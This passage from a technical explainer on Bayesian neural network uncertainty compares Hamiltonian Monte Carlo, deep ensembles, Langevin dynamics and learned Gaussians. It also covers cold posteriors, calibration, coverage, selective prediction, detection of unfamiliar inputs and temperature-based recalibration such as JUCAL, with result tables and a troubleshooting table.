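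For CIFAR-10, they used a 20-layer residual network and 40,960 training images. Batch normalisation makes the training examples depend on each other, so they replaced it with a method that treats each image separately. They also left out data augmentation, which randomly shifts and flips training images. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept 240. Each draw took 70,248 gradient steps and about an hour, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

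The chains hadn't fully converged, since some weights had clearly different distributions in different chains. Their predictions agreed much better. The standard convergence test found little difference between chains for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews.

The table compares methods that need less computation with this reference on CIFAR-10. "Same class" is the share of test images on which a method predicts the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. "Distance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' class probabilities, averaged over the images. For the reference, these two columns compare one chain with the other two. The last column is accuracy on test images corrupted in 16 ways, such as by noise, at five intensities.

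| Method | Accuracy | Same class | Distance | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field Gaussian, 50 draws | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

Langevin dynamics is a Markov chain method that uses minibatches and adds noise to ordinary training steps.

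On clean images, the near-exact posterior was the most accurate, and the deep ensemble approximated its predictions better than the mean-field Gaussian did, even though researchers often describe deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. The ensemble also used far more computation, taking 25,000 passes through the data, compared with 800 for the mean-field fit and 500 for the ordinary network. With 300 more passes than the ordinary network, the mean-field fit was three percentage points more accurate.

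On corrupted images, the near-exact posterior became the least accurate method, slightly behind one ordinary network. Its 720 averaged networks were less accurate than that single network on most kinds of corruption. Izmailov and colleagues looked for the reason in a smaller experiment on handwritten digits. Individual networks from the posterior fit the training data less closely than fully trained networks do. On clean images, averaging more than makes up for this. With strong random noise added to the images, an ordinary network reached nearly 60% accuracy and a single network from the posterior about 20%, and averaging no longer closed the gap.

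The exact posterior is only as good as its prior and likelihood, and neither describes corrupted images. A Bayesian method that does well on such images may therefore do so because it approximates the posterior poorly, as Izmailov and colleagues point out. Engineers who choose a method by these tests are choosing for robustness, which is a reasonable aim but not the same as accurate inference.

### Cold posteriors

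In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks predict better if the posterior is artificially sharpened. A posterior at temperature T is

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

so T = 1 is the ordinary posterior, and values below 1 give a "cold" posterior, concentrated around the most probable weights. They argued that at T = 1 a Bayesian network predicts worse than a single ordinarily trained one. If the prior, the likelihood and the sampling were all right, sharpening the posterior should not help, so the finding meant that at least one of them was wrong.

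Cooling the posterior differs from scaling down the KL term because it sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood. In the earlier one-weight example, with a likelihood cost of 5(w − 1)², the posterior has mean 0.91 and standard deviation 0.30. At T = 0.1, the cold posterior has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.10. Scaling the KL term by 0.1 also gives a standard deviation of 0.10, but it moves the mean to 0.99, close to the best-fitting value of 1.

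Izmailov and colleagues didn't find the cold posterior effect in their own experiments. When they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log loss than any other temperature they tried. They then ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation.

| Normalisation | Data augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
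|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Per image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when the training data were augmented and hurt when they were not, whichever normalisation the network used. With augmentation, the network trains on many versions of each image, which Izmailov and colleagues compare to having more data. But each image still counts only once in the formula for the posterior. At a temperature of 0.5 every label counts twice, so cooling may partly correct the undercount.

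*Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), a paper that argues for sampling methods, names the likelihood in classification as a second cause, citing papers from 2022. The reasoning is similar to the argument about augmentation. If the likelihood allows for more random label errors than the dataset contains, each label counts for too little, and cooling gives it more weight.

These replies make it unlikely that cold posteriors reveal a general fault in Bayesian inference for neural networks. They don't help an engineer who needs data augmentation to reach good accuracy, because there is no agreed way to include it in the standard posterior. That engineer still has to tune the temperature on held-out data. Cooling also improved accuracy on noisy digits, so it can help when the inputs change.

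### Ensembles, Markov chains and Gaussian fits in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which approximation to use. In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard. They write that methods that reach several peaks of the posterior consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates but also take the most computation.

Sommer and Rügamer cite results from recent papers to argue that Markov chain sampling has caught up with optimisation-based methods and is about to overtake them. They reason that a chain can now start from a good region found by ordinary training, so sampling takes about as long as the training did.

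| Network and data | Weights sampled | Compared with | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | Log loss | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | Log loss | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Averaged weights | Log loss | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 218 million of 8 billion | One ordinary network | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | 0.80 | 0.95 |

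Sampling did better on every measure in the table, but only the first two rows compare it with deep ensembles. In those two, sampling gave better probabilities, but accuracy was almost the same, at 91% against 90% on CIFAR-10 and 77% for both methods on Imagenette. In the Llama 3 experiment, sampling detected unfamiliar inputs better but had a higher loss on English text, 4.40 against 4.20. Sommer and Rügamer chose these results to support a position, and two of the four come from a paper by Sommer and other co-authors.

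They also compare running times on a small regression task, predicting the noise of aircraft wings. A deep ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain of 1,000 draws, and took longer. The network had only three layers of 16 units, so this shows little about large models. Storing and running 1,000 networks is also much harder if each has millions of weights. Sommer and Rügamer list storing and compressing draws as a main unsolved problem.

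Shen and colleagues found support for the learned Gaussian when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the IVON optimiser. Averaging predictions over weights drawn from IVON's Gaussian gave a lower log loss than plain training. This is consistent with the theorem about wide networks, because that theorem covers odd activation functions and residual networks normally use ReLU. The result doesn't show that IVON's Gaussian is close to the exact posterior, since beating one ordinary network on log loss is a much easier test.

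The three positions partly address different needs. IVON suits an engineer who can do only one training run. A deep ensemble needs several runs but no new software, and it outperformed a mean-field Gaussian on both clean and corrupted images in the study by Izmailov and colleagues. Sampling from trained starting points looks the most promising when the quality of the probabilities matters most, but few published studies compare it with deep ensembles on networks of more than a few tens of millions of weights.

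### Agreement for a shared wrong reason

Some errors would remain even if a program could sample from the exact posterior. Suppose a hospital scans most patients with suspected tumours on one machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of every image. A network that detects the mark predicts the training labels well, so the posterior gives such networks a high probability. If all the sampled networks use the mark, they agree, so the spread is low. On scans from another hospital, they may all make the same mistake.

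Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) tested its effect on ensembles of three networks. They grouped the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured the training images by class, so that a network could classify them by colour alone. They then tested the ensembles on plain images of the digit 0, which belongs to none of the classes. When at least 95% of the training images had their class's colour, the networks gave confident, contradictory answers, and the mutual information was close to its maximum. Without the shortcut, disagreement varied widely from image to image and was seldom complete. When the training data contained the shortcut, disagreement was therefore a much clearer sign that the zeros were unfamiliar.

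A weaker shortcut led to the opposite result. When the colour was a single pixel in every training image, the networks disagreed at first but began to agree again later in training. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann warn that shortcuts can also occur without conflict if all the networks learn the same one. The experiment used simple images and only three networks per ensemble, so it shows that both outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

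A wrong model class has a similar effect. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line with a known noise standard deviation of 0.1. The best line is y = x − 1/6. With 10,000 examples, the posterior is so concentrated on this line that the prediction at x = 2 is 1.83 with a standard deviation of about 0.005, while the true value is 4. More draws, a better approximation or more examples from the same range would not bring the spread close to the error, because every line that fits the data is close to the same wrong one. A deep ensemble of straight lines would have a similarly small spread. Neural networks are far more flexible than a line, but outside the range of their training data their predictions also depend on the shapes their architecture favours.

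## Checking the uncertainty before relying on it

Sampled networks can agree on a wrong answer, so judging the spread of their predictions requires labelled examples that were not used in training. Anyone deciding whether to accept a sampled-network system should ask for its results on such examples, and for the results of simpler systems on the same examples.

Engineers usually split the data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the means and standard deviations of the network's weights. They use the validation set to make every later choice, such as the weight on the KL term, the number of draws or the threshold for declining to answer. They use the test set for one final measurement. If they make those choices on the test set, the final result will look too good. For example, if ten settings are equally good and their measured log losses differ only by chance, with a standard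 deviation of 0.01, the best of the ten will look about 0.015 better than it is, on average.

### Log loss and calibration

Held-out log loss is a sensible first measure, because a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss only by stating the true probabilities. But a loss of 0.3 may be excellent on ambiguous images and poor on easy ones, so the loss is useful only in comparison with another system's loss on the same data. It also mixes accuracy with the quality of the probabilities, and a few confident mistakes can dominate it. Giving the true label a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 nats, as much as 87 examples that get 0.90. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the class probabilities and the one-hot label, so one mistake can add at most 2.

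A reliability diagram tests the probabilities more directly. The engineer groups the test examples by confidence, meaning each example's highest averaged probability, and plots each group's accuracy against its mean confidence. The table shows a made-up result for 1,000 images.

| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
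| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 123 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 450 | 0.96 | 441 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Accuracy is above confidence in every row, so this system is underconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of images:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

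Here it is (3 + 7 + 10.5 + 10 + 9) / 1,000, or about 0.04.

Part of that figure is due to chance. The first row has only 100 images, so the standard error of its accuracy is 0.05, larger than the gap of 0.03. A perfectly calibrated system with these confidences would still get an ECE of about 0.02 on 1,000 images, so an ECE of 0.02 on a test set this small does not show that a system is miscalibrated.

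A system can also have a low ECE and still be useless or unfair. If 8% of patients die, a model that gives every patient an 8% risk has an ECE of about zero but doesn't help the doctor identify who is at higher risk. Errors within a row can cancel out too. The 200 images in the fourth row could be 100 scans of adults, all classified correctly, and 100 scans of children with an accuracy of 0.80, and the table would show only the combined accuracy of 0.90. An engineer who knows which groups matter should make a separate table for each.

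### Interval coverage

In regression, the corresponding test counts how often the true value falls inside the predicted interval. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that this check can be made from new observations, without knowing the model's true parameters. With 1,000 independent test values, the measured coverage of a correct 95% interval has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

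Coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the intervals, is informative only alongside the intervals' width, because an interval wide enough to hold any value is always right. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) compares several methods for forecasting air pollution in Beijing. The intervals from a learned Gaussian contained 79% of the true values, and those from an ensemble of five networks contained only 31%, possibly because they left out the noise in the data. SWAG's intervals contained 97%, but they averaged 87 units wide, while its forecasts were off by about 10.5 units on average.

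Average coverage can also be right while coverage is poor for many individual inputs. *probly* tested this with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to decide how many classes to list so that the list contains the true one with a chosen probability. The test used images from MiceBone, a dataset with several human labels per image, which let the researchers compare each list with the full range of human answers. With a target of 90%, the lists contained the true label 90.0% of the time, but the listed classes accounted for at least 90% of the human answers on only 74% of the images.

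### Refusing the most uncertain inputs

If a system may pass difficult cases to a person, its uncertainty scores need to be highest for the inputs it is likely to get wrong. The test ranks the inputs by uncertainty, removes a growing share of the most uncertain ones and measures accuracy on the rest. In the calibration table, removing the 200 least confident images leaves 744 correct answers out of 800, so accuracy rises from 87.4% to 93.0%. Removing 200 images at random would leave accuracy at about 87.4%.

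A system can also get a better area under such a curve simply by making fewer mistakes. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales the area under the error curve so that a random order scores 1 and the best possible order scores 0. The best order sorts inputs by their true expected loss, which includes the aleatoric part.

This test doesn't measure calibration. If every confidence in the table were moved halfway towards 0.5, the order and the curve would stay the same. The test also doesn't show whose scans the system refuses. A system might reach 93% by sending nearly all scans of children to the doctor, which is acceptable only if the hospital knows and has the staff.

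For this use, a single network can compete with sampling. In the *probly* benchmark, an ordinary ResNet-50 was highly competitive on ImageNet, and the methods that beat it did so more because of how they built their ensembles than how they represented uncertainty. Toure and Stephens found more benefit from sampling on the Beijing data. The ensemble had the smallest error over all inputs, but Bayesian methods had smaller errors once the most uncertain inputs were removed. Their best method's error fell by 17.4% when it refused a fifth of the inputs.

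### Separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs

The usual measure is again AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) trained small networks to predict which of three proteins bind to a stretch of human RNA. They then ran the networks, without retraining, on the genomes of eight coronaviruses. The learned Gaussian and dropout methods used 100 runs per input, and the ensemble had ten networks. The last row of the table uses a threshold that 5% of the human sequences exceed.

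| | Learned Gaussian | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median standard deviation, human | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| Median standard deviation, virus | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Viral sequences above the threshold | 35% | 41% | 26% |

All three methods ranked most viral sequences above most human ones, but at this threshold each missed more than half of the viral ones. An AUROC of 0.87 looks better because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would raise far too many false alarms.

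The flags are even less useful in practice when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and a system flags 35% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 35 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the flagged predictions were wrong, because nobody has binding labels for the viruses.

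Paplhám and colleagues explain why this test can't replace the others. The ideal detector compares how common an input is in the new and old data, without using the labels. In their one-dimensional example, the best detector flags a region with few training points, while the best rule for reducing error rejects inputs from a region with heavy noise. They also ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with about fifty human labels each. A method's rank at detecting unfamiliar images was almost unrelated to its rank at finding the inputs where the model's avoidable error was largest. The correlation was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training set and 0.04 when they were very different.

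Detection can also get worse while other results improve. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) tracked a large image model through fine-tuning. On ImageNet-R, one of the sets of shifted images, AUROC peaked partway through and then fell by 0.059 with ordinary training and by 0.028 to 0.073 with two Bayesian last layers, while accuracy and log loss stayed stable or improved. The engineer therefore has to run every test on the final version of the network.

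### Total entropy or mutual information

The evidence favours using total entropy to decide which inputs to reject. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) compared total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for this task and found that total uncertainty worked best, as the theory predicts.

Studies disagree on whether mutual information or total entropy better detects unfamiliar inputs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, report that mutual information performed best, and *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found it more informative than entropy for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. But Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, notes that mutual information has done worse than total entropy in Bayesian neural networks, and proposes replacement scores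 that measure disagreement before the softmax. These often clearly beat mutual information but only matched total entropy. Networks drawn from a single Gaussian tend to agree too much, which may explain why the results differ. With a learned Gaussian, it is safest to compute both mutual information and total entropy on validation data that includes some unfamiliar inputs.

In active learning, mutual information did better than total entropy in the experiments of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. In the *probly* benchmark, however, total uncertainty consistently picked more useful examples than epistemic uncertainty on two tables of numerical data. No method beat using a plain network to select the examples where its top two probabilities were closest, and most did no better than random choice. On CIFAR-10, the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty was smaller.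 The benchmark's explanation for the advantage of total uncertainty is that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where labels help.

### Three systems to compare with

Sampling multiplies the computation for each prediction by S, so it has to beat systems that need less.

The mean-weight network uses the same training and needs only one run per prediction. If its test results match those of the sampled average, sampling the weights has no benefit for what those tests measure.

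The second comparison adds temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(f / T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. With T = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The engineer picks the T with the lowest log loss on the validation set rather than the training set, because the network fits the training labels so closely that high confidence looks justified there. A single T can remove much of the overconfidence, but it can't change which class a network picks. With two classes, it also can't change the order of the inputs by confidence, so the refusal curve and AUROC stay the same. If sampling improves only the log loss, and by no more than a temperature does, the temperature is the better choice.

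The third system is a deep ensemble with the same number of runs per prediction. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) has a good design for this test. It compares a four-network ensemble, dropout with four runs and a single network on clean, heavily corrupted and unfamiliar images, with confidence intervals over repeated training. Comparing 100 draws with a five-network ensemble is also useful, but the ensemble then needs only a twentieth of the computation at prediction time, so equal results favor the ensemble. However, it needs five training runs, which matters if the system must be retrained every week.

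Each system also needs its own tuning on the validation set, with a similar number of attempts. Otherwise the comparison mostly measures which system its builders worked on longest. The sampled average should have a temperature too, however good q(w) is.

### Why an average of calibrated networks is underconfident

Suppose each of S networks is calibrated, so that its mean confidence equals its accuracy. Let C and A be the confidence and accuracy of the averaged prediction, and C̄ and Ā the means of the single networks' confidences and accuracies. Then

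C ≤ C̄ = Ā, and usually Ā ≤ A

Averaging the predictions of several calibrated networks, whose mean confidence matches their accuracy, can make the result underconfident. The averaged prediction is never more confident than the networks are on average, and it is usually a little more accurate. If three networks each have an accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.80, their average might have an accuracy of 0.83 and a mean confidence of 0.76. It is then underconfident by 0.07, and the gap tends to grow as the networks disagree more.

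*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) demonstrated the effect in theory and in experiments, and concluded that engineers should calibrate the final prediction instead of the individual networks. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasting, found that its ensembles had a worse ECE than almost all of their member networks, mainly because their short-range forecasts were underconfident. It notes that variational methods that average predictions can have the same problem. Temperature scaling corrected the ensembles' calibration and their poor short-range log loss.

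The engineer can apply the temperature before or after averaging the networks' probabilities. Suppose two networks give class A probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60 on one scan, and both give 0.75 on another. Both averages are 0.75. Rescaling the averages with T = 0.8 turns both into 0.80. Rescaling each network's probability with the same T and then averaging gives 0.78 for the first scan and 0.80 for the second, so the prediction is slightly less confident for the scan on which the networks disagree.

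Rescaling after averaging never changes the predicted class, so it is the safer default. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) favours applying one shared temperature before averaging, partly because engineers can then inspect the individual networks, though this may change the predicted class. Either way, the temperature has to minimise the log loss of the averaged prediction. Fitting a separate temperature to each network makes the average underconfident again, and it makes no sense when the program draws new networks for every prediction.

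### Rescaling the two kinds of uncertainty separately

A single temperature raises or lowers all uncertainty together. A system may be underconfident near its training data and overconfident far from it, and then any one T makes one of the two errors worse. JUCAL, from Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, uses two numbers:

p = (1/S) Σ_s softmax( ((1 − c_2) f̄ + c_2 f_s) / c_1 )

where f_s are the scores of network s and f̄ is their average. The number c_1 is an ordinary temperature and mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. The number c_2 moves each network's scores away from the average if it is above 1, and towards it if it is below 1, so it adjusts the disagreement. The program tries a grid of pairs on calibration data and keeps the one with the lowest log loss.

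With c_1 = 0.8 and c_2 = 2, the average probability for the scan on which both networks gave 0.75 rises to 0.80. For the other scan, the networks' probabilities change from 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.98 and 0.35, so their average falls from 0.75 to 0.67. A single temperature applied to the two averages could not have raised one and lowered the other, because both started at 0.75.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters, fine-tuned for six text-classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it. JUCAL lowered log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. It also shrank the sets of classes needed to include the true label 99% of the time (99.9% on one task) by up to 20%. On most of the datasets, five networks with JUCAL did better than fifty with an ordinary temperature, using a tenth of the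 computation. Temperature scaling of the average left the ranking of inputs by uncertainty unchanged, while JUCAL improved it. Rescaling each network before averaging also improved the ranking and the set sizes, so part of the gain doesn't depend on the second number.

The estimated epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training data grew, while the aleatoric uncertainty usually did not. Both should behave this way, but Wimmer and colleagues had found that uncorrected estimates often don't.

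These experiments used separately trained networks and rather large calibration sets. Heiss and colleagues write that the method extends easily to Bayesian networks, and a c_2 above 1 is an obvious thing to try when the learned Gaussian is too narrow. But c_2 only multiplies existing disagreement, so it has no effect on an unfamiliar input if all the sampled networks give it the same scores. Its value is also fitted to the disagreements in the calibration data, which may be very different from those on inputs from another hospital.

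### Results on changed inputs

Haußmann and colleagues warn that most uncertainty methods are calibrated only for data like the training data. A separate test on changed inputs is therefore necessary, and Toure and Stephens ran three:

- They trained on 40,406 intensive-care records of adults to predict death, and used 5,357 records of newborns as unfamiliar inputs.
- They trained on air pollution in Beijing and used Guangzhou, which has a subtropical climate.
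- They trained on the sentiment of film reviews and used news articles.

The table leaves out their own method. Each figure is an average over four or five training runs.

| Task | Measure | One network | Learned Gaussian | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Log loss, adults | 0.284 | 0.401 | 0.300 |
| Intensive care | AUROC, newborns | 0.500 | 0.770 | 0.738 |
| Air pollution | AUROC, Guangzhou | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.730 |
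| Film reviews | Accuracy | 81.2% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| Film reviews | Log loss | 0.490 | 0.552 | 0.434 |
| Film reviews | AUROC, news | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.657 |

The learned Gaussian did worse than one ordinary network on log loss in both classification tasks. It detected newborns slightly better than the ensemble, but the 0.03 difference is smaller than the variation between runs. On air pollution it detected nothing. Based on these results, a buyer would reject it for the film reviews and the pollution forecasts.

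The single network's 0.500 is an artifact of the scores, which measure disagreement. One network always has zero disagreement, so all inputs tie. The entropy of its predictions might have separated the two groups well, and the table doesn't rule that out.

Toure and Stephens's method writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and learns Gaussians for their entries, so that the weights vary together. It reached an AUROC of 0.802 on newborns and 0.710 on Guangzhou, with about a third as many learned numbers as the learned Gaussian. Its log loss on adults, 0.433, was worse than the learned Gaussian's. Toure and Stephens had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, but the jump from 0.492 to 0.710 on Guangzhou is large and fits the argument that independent weights lose important uncertainty.

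All these methods do worse on corrupted photographs. On CIFAR-100 images with the second of five levels of corruption, *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports a log loss of 1.81 for a deep ensemble, 2.00 for a Laplace-type posterior around one solution and 2.04 for dropout. The ensemble's lead widened at the highest level. Even ensembles can be poorly calibrated on corrupted images, though. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), ensembles trained from scratch had an ECE of more than 16% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. With a pretrained vision transformer on corrupted ImageNet images, an ensemble's ECE stayed at about 1–2%, while a single network's went from 4% to 10%. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that fitting a temperature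 on clean images helped substantially less under severe corruption, especially noise.

A better posterior can help detect a change in the input data. In a test on radio galaxies with 200 draws, *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (2025) found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo detected galaxies from a different survey more reliably than IVON did. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is far too slow for large networks, so this result is mostly a reason to distrust a learned Gaussian, such as IVON's, when it gives low uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

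### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Saran and colleagues ran into two common faults. Dropout was uncertain about every cell in a cell-classification task, with a median standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.22, which could not be seen from its accuracy of 98–99%. In one task, the learned Gaussian reached an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.95 in four training runs but only 0.65 in the fifth, an inconsistency that a single run would not have shown.

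| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No spread on any input | σ never left its small starting value, or the program reuses one draw | Compare σ before and after training; start it higher; confirm that the draws differ |
| Similar spread on every input | Too much noise in the weights: a KL term that counts too heavily, or a high dropout rate | Check the scaling of the KL term; lower the dropout rate; compare with the mean-weight network |
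| Results change when the program redraws the weights | Too few draws | Raise S until repeated results agree to the precision the user needs |
| Results change from one training run to the next | Unstable training, or runs that reach different solutions | Train longer, with several draws per step; report all runs; average several trained networks |
| High confidence far from the training data | A Gaussian that is too narrow, or a shortcut that all the networks share | Try an ensemble or correlated weights; add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs; collect data from the new source |
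| Accuracy above confidence on held-out data | Averaging networks that were already calibrated | Fit a temperature below 1 to the average, or use JUCAL |
| Confidence above accuracy on held-out data | Overfitting, or networks that are too alike | Fit a temperature above 1; check the spread |
| Good calibration overall, poor for one group | Errors in different groups cancel | Test each group separately; collect more data for the weak one |
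| Refusing uncertain inputs barely raises accuracy | A score that leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, or confident mistakes | Rank by total entropy; inspect the most confident errors |
| Good test results, poor results in use | The inputs have changed since the test | Keep labelling a sample of new inputs and repeat the tests on them |
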